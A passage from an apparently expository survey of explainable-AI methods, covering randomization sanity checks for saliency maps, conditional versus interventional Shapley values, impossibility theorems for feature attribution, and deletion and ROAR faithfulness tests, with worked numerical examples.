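Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand colour filters of 3 × 3 pixels are enough to keep the error below 0.1. They extend the argument to deep random networks, and to DeconvNet when the network has max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small area. The argument does not apply directly to trained networks, because training makes the weights less random, but they observed the same behaviour in a trained VGG-16 network. For a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet each gave almost the same map for the top class as for randomly chosen classes.

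*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that the problem affects many more methods, including popular versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP's basic rule redistributes both positive and negative relevance, but the z⁺ rule keeps only the positive contributions, so each layer redistributes relevance through a matrix of non-negative numbers.

Multiplying many such tables together gradually erases the starting point. Suppose that in every layer, unit 1 passes 0.7 of its relevance to unit 1 below and 0.3 to unit 2, while unit 2 passes on 0.4 and 0.6. The following table shows where one unit of relevance ends up:

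| Layers passed | Starting at unit 1 | Starting at unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |

If the two units at the top stand for "cat" and "dog", their maps are almost the same after four layers. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the later layers can only rescale the map, and normalising the map for display removes that rescaling. The z⁺ rule on VGG-16 produced practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. Other researchers had already used this version of LRP to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

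Sixt and colleagues tested eight methods that alter the backward pass on three networks and found that only DeepLIFT's maps depended properly on the later layers. They attribute this to DeepLIFT's rule for linear layers, which lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT had the same problem as the other methods. LRP can avoid the problem by giving negative contributions a large enough weight, but its maps then become noisy.

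The matrix proof does not cover guided backpropagation, which applies extra ReLUs that make the backward pass nonlinear. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a single theory that covers guided backpropagation, LRP and a related method called RectGrad, and claims to rely on milder assumptions than the earlier proofs.

### The choice of task and network

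In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but question whether the weight test shows that guided backpropagation's maps do not. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to. A trained network should also respond to the digit, so the two networks' maps could be similar and both be right. Many ImageNet photographs might have the same effect, because they show a single object near the centre.

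Yona and Greenfeld put this in terms of causes. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also supplies the images used in the comparison, so it can distort the apparent effect of the network on the map. Their correction averages over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ] · P(t | x)

S(x; Mₜ) is the saliency map of image x for a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original weight test corresponds to this sum taken over natural tasks only.

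They then designed tasks for which the correct map was known. In one, a random shape appeared next to some of the digits. One network was trained to name the digit and another to recognise the added shape, and each was right 99% of the time. On the same image, guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, each image was a pair of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After training, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both gave positive scores only to the espresso, while for a random network the scores covered both photographs.

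These experiments show that guided backpropagation's maps can depend on what a network has learned. But they cover only two methods and rest on example images. The trained and random networks also differed in every layer, so the experiments do not contradict Sixt and colleagues' finding that the last layers hardly affect the map. Yona and Greenfeld concede that the requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones once the tasks vary in this way.

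The network matters as well. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the tests to networks that both name objects and draw boxes around them. They explained three detectors with guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of each, then judged by eye how much the maps changed when the weights were random. The highest possible score was 7:

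| Detector | Guided backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated Gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. For example, guided backpropagation behaves like the plain gradient on EfficientDet-D0 because its special rule for ReLUs never applies in a network that has none. With Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern, which kept SSIM high even though the pattern had shifted across the image.

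The study is small, with 15 images in the weight test, and its conclusions are inconsistent. It reports in one place that all the methods pass the weight test and in another that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. The label test used sonar images of marine debris and one type of detector, SSD. All the methods passed, but for some object classes the maps differed only in intensity and texture, so Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend checking each class separately.

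### Problems with the measurements

Binder and colleagues, five of whom had also helped to devise LRP, accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour does. They object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One reason is that noisy maps get better results. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two matching patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If two patches are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result in the weight test. A method that drew every map at random would do as well as possible. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of the plain gradient's good result may come from its speckle. The same effect may explain why Grad-CAM's smooth maps did so poorly on SSIM.

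Binder and colleagues also point out that randomizing a network from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, no layer above them can, whatever its weights, so a faithful map should still give that pixel a score near zero. When they randomized the upper layers of VGG-16, LRP still gave low scores to the surface of a lake and to grass in the photographs, and still highlighted a fish's outline and a flagstick.

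Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of weak activations will outweigh a group of strong ones after both pass through random weights. If the groups are the same size and every strong activation is at least ten times every weak one, their formula gives a chance of about 3%. The parts of the image that produced the strong activations will therefore probably still dominate the output.

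Randomizing a layer may barely affect the output of a network with skip connections, which carry the layer's input around it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. LRP's maps also hardly changed. A faithful method should produce this result, but it would count against LRP in the weight test.

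Binder and colleagues compared the weight test with a check that blurs the highest-scoring regions of a photograph and measures how far the network's output falls. Here, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Blurring has the weakness of producing partly implausible images. But the weight test relies on an implausible network, and they do not see what it measures about a network that someone would use.

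*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduces two revised versions of the weight test. One of them, Smooth MPRT (Model Parameter Randomisation Test), averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before making the comparison, and randomizes the network from the bottom up. Under this test, the gradient-based methods did worse, while guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule hardly changed. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for only a small part of the gap.

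Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and calculates their entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. With ξ for the entropy of the trained network's map and ξ̂ for that of the fully randomized network's map, the result is

(ξ̂ − ξ) / ξ

For example, if 90% of the scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is about 0.33. If randomizing the network splits the scores equally between the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the result is about 1.1. A random network is expected to produce a less orderly map.

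On this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. No method was best across all datasets and networks. Hedström and colleagues also included maps of noise, which generally ranked lower than in the original test, as they should. But in some settings the noise still ranked above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad by a small margin, so a low rank does not reliably identify a useless map.

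Hedström and colleagues then measured whether each test's results stayed stable under tiny changes to the images or weights and shifted under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in different settings, and the revised versions scored between 0.53 and 0.74. The revised versions usually did better, though the difference was not always statistically significant. These results support using the revised versions, but not relying on any of the three tests to rank saliency methods.

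### Reading a pass or a failure

Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomization changes the map at all. By that standard, every method that Hedström and colleagues tested passes, including guided backpropagation, whose maps change to some degree. Adebayo and colleagues had said guided backpropagation failed because the change was too slight to see. Such a change is of little use to a developer who compares maps by eye.

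A failure is good evidence against a method if the network's outputs changed substantially and the map did not. The developer needs to check the outputs first, especially in a network with skip connections. Using images with several objects also helps, because a map of the correct object then differs from a map of whatever stands out. Even then, the result applies only to that kind of network and task. Guided backpropagation failed on Inception v3, but on a network without ReLUs it is the same as the plain gradient, which passed.

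Passing these tests is much weaker evidence for a method than failing them is against it. A program that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights as the random seed, would pass both tests without explaining anything. Researchers still sometimes treat a pass as stronger evidence than it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret and applies the weight test to its maps. After randomization, the maps have a low correlation with the originals, and the paper infers that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The low correlation shows that the maps depend on the weights, but it doesn't show that they highlight the right pixels.

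## When do Shapley values misstate what a model relies on?

SHAP's uniqueness theorem determines how to divide credit among features only once someone has defined what it means for a feature to be absent. A trained network has no setting for "unknown", so the software has to substitute values for the absent features. Different substitutes can give very different scores for the same prediction.

### A copied feature

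Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with a model that has two inputs but uses only one:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

In their data, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. The only inputs that ever occur are therefore (0, 0) and (1, 1). If S is the set of known features and x_S their values, there are two common definitions of a coalition's value:

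- The conditional version, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], averages the output over data points that match the known features.
- The interventional version, E[f(x_S, X_rest)], keeps the known features fixed and draws the others from the whole dataset, whether or not the combination is realistic.

At the input (1, 1), they give these values:

| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
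| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. In the data, x₂ = 1 guarantees that x₁ = 1, so the conditional average is 1. The interventional version ignores that link and sets x₁ to 0 half the time. Averaging over the two joining orders gives

conditional: φ₁ = (½ + 0)/2 = ¼ and φ₂ = (½ + 0)/2 = ¼

interventional: φ₁ = (½ + ½)/2 = ½ and φ₂ = (0 + 0)/2 = 0

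Both pairs sum to ½, the difference between the output and its average, as completeness requires. The conditional version gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses. The interventional version gives that feature no credit, but it requires running the model on (0, 1), an off-manifold input. The output is still meaningful here because the model's formula is the same for every input, but a trained network's output on such an input may be meaningless.

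### The case for intervention

Janzing and colleagues treat a program's inputs as causes of its output. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers someone enters into the program. Entering a different number for x₂ doesn't change the person or the number entered for x₁. The interventional version averages over such changes and requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs determine the output.

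Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional averages and assume independent features only to simplify the calculation. Janzing and colleagues think the simplified calculation is the right method, and they wrote their paper partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

Conditional scores can mislead about the direction of an effect. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the model 100x + y on data where (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. The conditional score of y is about 16 at (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1), although the model's output always rises with y. The score falls because half of the points with y = 1 have x = 0, which lowers the output by 100.

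Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version gave scores to the other seven as well, partly because hardly any patients share exact measurements. If every value in a patient's record is unique, the first feature added to the coalition identifies the patient and gets all the credit. Every feature comes first equally often, so they all get the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting patients as a match if their values were merely close, but the scores then depended on how close the values had to be.

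### The case for staying on the data manifold

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend the conditional version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Suppose that x₁ in the copied-feature example records a person's sex and x₂ is a perfect proxy for it. A model that uses x₂ makes the same decision for every real person as a model that uses x₁. The interventional score of sex is ½ for the model that uses x₁ and 0 for the model that uses x₂, while the conditional score is ¼ for both. Anyone checking for discrimination would have reason to worry about both models.

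Frye and colleagues produced this effect with census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but its average interventional score for sex across the dataset was zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar.

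A model's builder can also exploit the impossible inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations look fair.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, arguing that no post-hoc method can certify that a model reasons fairly without added causal assumptions, because observational data alone cannot settle the question. In the case of the copied feature, for example, a lender cannot tell from the data whether to treat the feature as legitimate information or as a proxy for sex.

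In another experiment, Frye and colleagues generated data with 20 features that normally agree with one another. In the outliers, the first five features disagreed with the rest. A detector based on decision trees found every outlier. An explanation counted as correct if it gave those five features the five highest scores. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. But Frye and colleagues based the correct answer on how they generated the data, not on the detector's calculations, and this favours a method that explains the data.

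As a model improves, its conditional Shapley values come closer to explaining the data. For a perfect model, the value of a coalition is the probability of the label given the known features. Frye and colleagues checked this with a model that used people's consumption of ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original model's conditional Shapley values. These values may suit a researcher who wants to know which features carry information, but a developer looking for a bug needs to know which features the model uses.

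### One name for several quantities

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that these differences make the claim of a unique solution meaningless. They add a version that fills in every absent feature from a single baseline. Averaging it over many baselines drawn from the data gives the interventional version. The table compares the three in the copied-feature example:

| Version | Source of absent values | Scores of x₁ and x₂ | Question |
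|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Matching data points | ¼, ¼ | How does learning this value change the output one would expect? |
| Interventional | The whole dataset | ½, 0 | How does entering this value, in place of a typical one, change the output? |
| Single baseline | One input, here (0, 0) | 1, 0 | How does entering this value, in place of the baseline's, change the output? |

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the single-baseline version of Shapley values is the only one that meets all their requirements, which include a zero score for unused features and no dependence on units of measurement. The user still has to choose the baseline, which they consider useful. For example, the baseline for a refused loan applicant could have the applicant's own age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

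They also found a gap in the original SHAP theorem. Lundberg and Lee claim that only one set of scores can satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. A simplified form of the counterexample uses the model x₁x₂x₃, adds the features in a fixed order, and scores each by how much it changes the output. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, adding x₁ and then x₂ changes nothing, and adding x₃ raises the output by 1. The scores 0, 0 and 1 satisfy all three requirements, but the Shapley values are ⅓ each. The theorem also needs symmetry, which requires interchangeable features to have equal scores.

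Users may not know which version their software computes. Kumar and colleagues classify Kernel SHAP as interventional in practice, although its definition is conditional. They classify the original Tree SHAP as conditional because it estimates averages from the training examples that reach each leaf. But a tree has no information about features it does not use, so this method would give x₂ a score of zero in the copied-feature example. Frye and colleagues found that Tree SHAP's scores were closer to interventional scores than to conditional ones. According to Janzing and colleagues, the SHAP software has since switched to the interventional version for trees.

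Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values a catch-22. The interventional version depends on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs, while the conditional version depends on which features someone chooses to include. For example, suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each of which is −1 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1), each gets a score of ½. If the dataset also contains C, a copy of B, the conditional scores become ⅔ for A and ⅙ each for B and C. B and C together now get ⅓, less than the ½ that B got alone, although the model's predictions are the same.

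Causal knowledge can settle some of these cases. Kumar and colleagues discuss asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders where causes join before their effects. If x₁ causes x₂ in the copied-feature example, x₁ gets ½ and x₂ gets 0. If x₂ causes x₁, the scores are reversed, so x₁ gets 0 even though it is the feature the model uses. Kumar and colleagues regard this dependence on prior knowledge as a significant limitation, whereas *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) looks for a definition between the conditional and interventional ones.

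Correlated features also make it risky to use SHAP scores to learn about the world. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten mostly correlated features from 1,500 people. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked the features differently. Body-mass index, for example, came last in two models, seventh in another and third in the fourth. SHAP may have described every model correctly, because correlated features allow models to reach similar accuracy in different ways. Even so, a ranking from one model is poor evidence about which risk factors matter. (Suppressor variables, which help a model although they are unrelated to the outcome, cause further trouble.)

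### Why exact scores are hard to compute

Exact SHAP scores are hard to compute partly because of completeness, the property that the scores for an input sum to the model's output minus its average output. Suppose a network takes independent features that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. Anyone who could compute its scores efficiently could also compute its average output, which is the share of all possible inputs that produce a 1. Because a network can represent any logical formula, computing this share can require counting a formula's solutions, and nobody knows an efficient general method for that. Decision trees don't have this problem because their average output is an easy sum over the leaves.

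The conditional version also requires modeling the data. Kumar and colleagues note that with d features, exact scores require knowing 2ᵈ distributions, one for each coalition. Even for a model as simple as f = x₁, the software has to predict x₁ from every combination of the other features. Frye and colleagues train an additional model to generate realistic values for the absent features, or to predict the coalition values directly, so the explanation also contains that model's errors.

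### What averaging does to interactions

Shapley values can hide how features work together even when the features are independent and the two versions agree. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero:

f(x) = x₁ · x₂ · … · x_d

If any feature is absent, the average output is zero, so the last feature added gets all the credit. Each feature is last equally often, so each gets f(x)/d, regardless of the feature's value. At (10, 0.1), both features get ½, even though raising the second by 1 would add 10 to the output and raising the first by 1 would add only 0.1.

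An equal split is defensible because neither feature produces anything without the other. A gradient would show which feature the output is more sensitive to. But the scores do not show that the model multiplies its inputs. Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to additivity, the requirement that the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate scores. Additivity makes sense for linear models, but game theorists have described it as a mathematical convenience. Without it, the credit could also be divided in other ways.

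One remedy is to score groups of features as well as single ones. A post by Jessica on a Columbia University statistics blog summarises a 2023 talk by the machine-learning theorist Ulrike von Luxburg about n-Shapley values, which score every group of up to n features. These scores describe a model faithfully if n is at least the size of the largest group of features that interact. Ordinary SHAP is the case n = 1, so this guarantee covers it only for models without interactions. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to score, so the guarantee is most useful for simple models, which people can understand without these scores.

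Correlation makes even a full list of interactions ambiguous. In the copied-feature data, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ are the same function, so the output could be due to either feature alone or to the pair. Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge there is no standard way to choose between such descriptions when some combinations of binary features never occur, which they think is the most common situation in practice. Their own method, which they call a heuristic, favours descriptions with few terms.

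### Irrelevant features with higher scores

Huang and Marques-Silva judge SHAP against a logical definition of relevance. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any member were dropped. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends such results to Boolean functions (functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1) with arbitrarily many variables.

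The effect is easy to reproduce with a small model whose two features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1:

f(1, 0) = 1, f(1, 1) = 1, f(0, 0) = 4, f(0, 1) = 0

At (1, 1), x₁ guarantees the output of 1 by itself, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. The coalition values are 1.5 for no features, 1 for x₁, 0.5 for x₂ and 1 for both. The scores are

φ₁ = (−0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0 and φ₂ = (−1 + 0)/2 = −½

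Learning x₁ changes the expected output whether x₁ is added before or after the other feature, but the two changes have opposite signs and cancel, so its Shapley value is zero. A user who took that zero to mean "no effect" would dismiss the only feature that determines the output.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to including coalitions that should not count. One correction keeps the Shapley formula but gives a coalition a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a different measure that respects relevance, and expect it to be efficient to compute for some models, such as decision trees. For a deep network with thousands of inputs, even checking whether a set of features guarantees the output could be very hard.

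SHAP's defenders can reply that it has a different purpose, which is to explain why the output is 1 instead of the average, 1.5. x₂ = 1 is part of the reason because it rules out the input with an output of 4. The logical standard also includes off-manifold inputs, since it considers every combination of the other features, even impossible ones. Huang and Marques-Silva's examples support the conclusion that a score of zero does not show that the model ignores a feature, which is narrower than their claim that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed for explanation.

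### The impossibility theorem

A positive Shapley value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so x gets a Shapley value of 2 at that point. But 2 is the function's maximum, so any change in x would lower the output.

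Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of failure affects every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the same score as it would if its function were the whole model.

Two models of a single feature show how the proof works. The input is x = 0 and the baseline is x = 2:

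- Model A rises from −1 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1, then falls to −1 at x = 2.
- Model B falls from 1 at x = −1 to −1 at x = 1, then stays at −1.

Both models output 0 at the input and −1 at the baseline, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. Yet a small increase in x raises the output of Model A and lowers the output of Model B. The two scores remain equal even if we add features that neither model uses, because linearity requires the score of x to stay the same.

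The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

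Under these assumptions, a user tries to tell two behaviours apart, such as "rising" and "falling", from the scores alone. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst-case model. Whatever rule the user applies,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin and ignoring the scores does equally well.

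The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce models for which the scores are misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with an average-case result. For models of the form axⁿ − x with a random a, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time, under mild conditions on the baseline.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved features by up to 10% of their range in each direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance, both at telling which direction raised the output more and at identifying features that strongly affected it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. Every method performed close to chance on images, but the features there were single pixels, and people usually use heat maps to look at larger regions.

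These tests evaluate SHAP on questions about small changes, while SHAP compares an input with a baseline that may be far from it. But people do use SHAP to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, which applies to very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also proves that scoring whole groups can succeed where scoring single features fails, and uses this to motivate networks that learn the groups. This approach requires building a new model, so it does not help explain an existing one.

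The theorem does not rule out other methods. A gradient reliably shows whether a model responds to a small enough change, because it does not depend on a baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model many times. For example, to find out whether a higher credit score would help an applicant, one can raise the score in steps and observe the output. If income and debt stay fixed, some of the resulting applicants may be unrealistic, as with counterfactual explanations.

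## How can an explanation be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Randomization tests show whether a map depends on the network, but not whether it marks the right pixels. To learn more, researchers derive a prediction from the explanation and check it. For example, if a map ranks some pixels as most important, destroying them should degrade the network's output more than destroying others.

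### Deleting the top-ranked pixels

The deletion test sorts an image's pixels by score, replaces the highest-scoring ones step by step with a neutral value, and reruns the network after each step. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give a common way to summarise the result, averaged over all test images:

(1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k of the L steps, and f is the network's probability for the class it originally predicted. A large value counts in favour of the map. Some researchers delete the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case a small value is better. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first.

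The result depends on the replacement value, even for a linear model. Suppose f = 2x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 3). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3, so x₂ should rank first, as it does in gradient × input. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead shifts the output by 1 on average for x₁ and by ½ for x₂, so x₁ should rank first, as it does in the plain gradient. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, for linear models, replacement with zeros favours gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, while added noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

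They found the same instability in a deep network. The ranking of over 15 explanation methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs changed with the replacement value, so a researcher could pick a value that puts a favoured method first.

Deletion also produces off-manifold inputs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information had survived, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

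Insertion rankings are more stable, but Picard and colleagues think this reflects a flaw in the test. It starts from an image that is nothing like a photograph and gives high scores to any method that quickly makes the image look normal to the network. About 80% of the insertion score came from clearly off-manifold images, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from more realistic ones. None of the usual replacement values both removed information well and kept the images realistic. Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement image for each network, designed to leave the network's second-to-last layer inactive. This improves the trade-off but makes the test depend on another optimisation procedure.

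### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate missing information from unfamiliar images. It has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map found the informative pixels.

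They repeated this for 18 ways of scoring pixels and five levels of removal, and trained five networks each time. As controls, they included a random ranking and an edge detector. The following table shows the accuracy, in per cent, after removal of the top 90% of pixels:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
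| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Three of the best-known methods did worse than random guessing, and SmoothGrad was no better. On Food 101, a network still reached 83.14% accuracy without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest. VarGrad, which also computes gradients for noisy copies of the image but takes their variance instead of their mean, did far better than any other method in the table.

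Part of the poor result comes from how the pixels were ranked. Hooker and colleagues sorted by signed score, so pixels with large negative scores came last. When they squared the scores first, the three methods did slightly better than random. The table therefore somewhat understates how useful the maps are to a developer who ignores the signs. Hooker and colleagues also claim that the three methods did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal, but their own figures show guided backpropagation doing slightly better at 10% on all three datasets.

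Much of VarGrad's advantage may come from the shape of its maps. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a network can often fill in scattered missing pixels, but not a missing region. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels all over the image. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered finished maps without using the model or the data. These changes could not add information about the model, but they often improved the ROAR result, and blurrier maps tended to do better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on small photographs, where smoothing one method's maps made it perform as well as Grad-CAM.

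A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. In the earlier example of a model that uses x₁ and ignores its exact copy x₂, a correct explanation ranks x₁ first. If x₁ is removed and the model is retrained, the new model uses x₂ with no loss of accuracy, so the correct explanation looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem and suggest looking for a sudden fall in accuracy as more features are removed. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. That is useful, but it doesn't show which features a particular network relied on in a particular photograph.

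### When the tests disagree

Tomsett and colleagues applied checks from psychological testing to tests of faithfulness. If several tests all measure faithfulness, they should broadly agree, as two good intelligence tests should. The team trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes and scored four explanation methods and an edge detector on 10,000 images.

Deleting the least relevant pixels first, instead of the most relevant, reversed the ranking. Gradient × input was the best method when the most relevant pixels were deleted first (with the average colour as the replacement) and the worst when the least relevant were deleted first. The edge detector was among the best in the second test. It gives low scores to large patches of uniform colour, and replacing those patches with an average colour removes little that the network needs, so the edge detector can do well without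 using any information about the network.

The tests also ranked the methods inconsistently from one image to the next. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 if a test ranks the methods in the same order on every image and 0 if the order is random. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. An average over thousands of images may therefore be little help in choosing a method for a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues used only one network and stress that their findings show these problems can occur but don't establish how common they are.

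Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements, because the tests define faithfulness differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common definitions can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them apply to explanations that pick out a few words of a text:

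- Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when only the chosen words remain. A small fall is good.
- Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when the chosen words are removed. A large fall is good.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "superb, not disappointing" a positive score of 0.9. Keeping only "superb" leaves the score at 0.9, while keeping only "not" lowers it by 0.4, to 0.5, so "superb" is the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing "superb" lowers the score by only 0.1, to 0.8, while removing "not" lowers it by 0.5, to 0.4, so "not" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. Both results accurately describe how the classifier behaves.

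Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that whoever runs the test has to justify those choices by the explanation's purpose. A definition of faithfulness can also guarantee that some methods pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that some researchers test whether scores add up to the change in output, a test that methods built for completeness pass by design.

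### When the methods disagree

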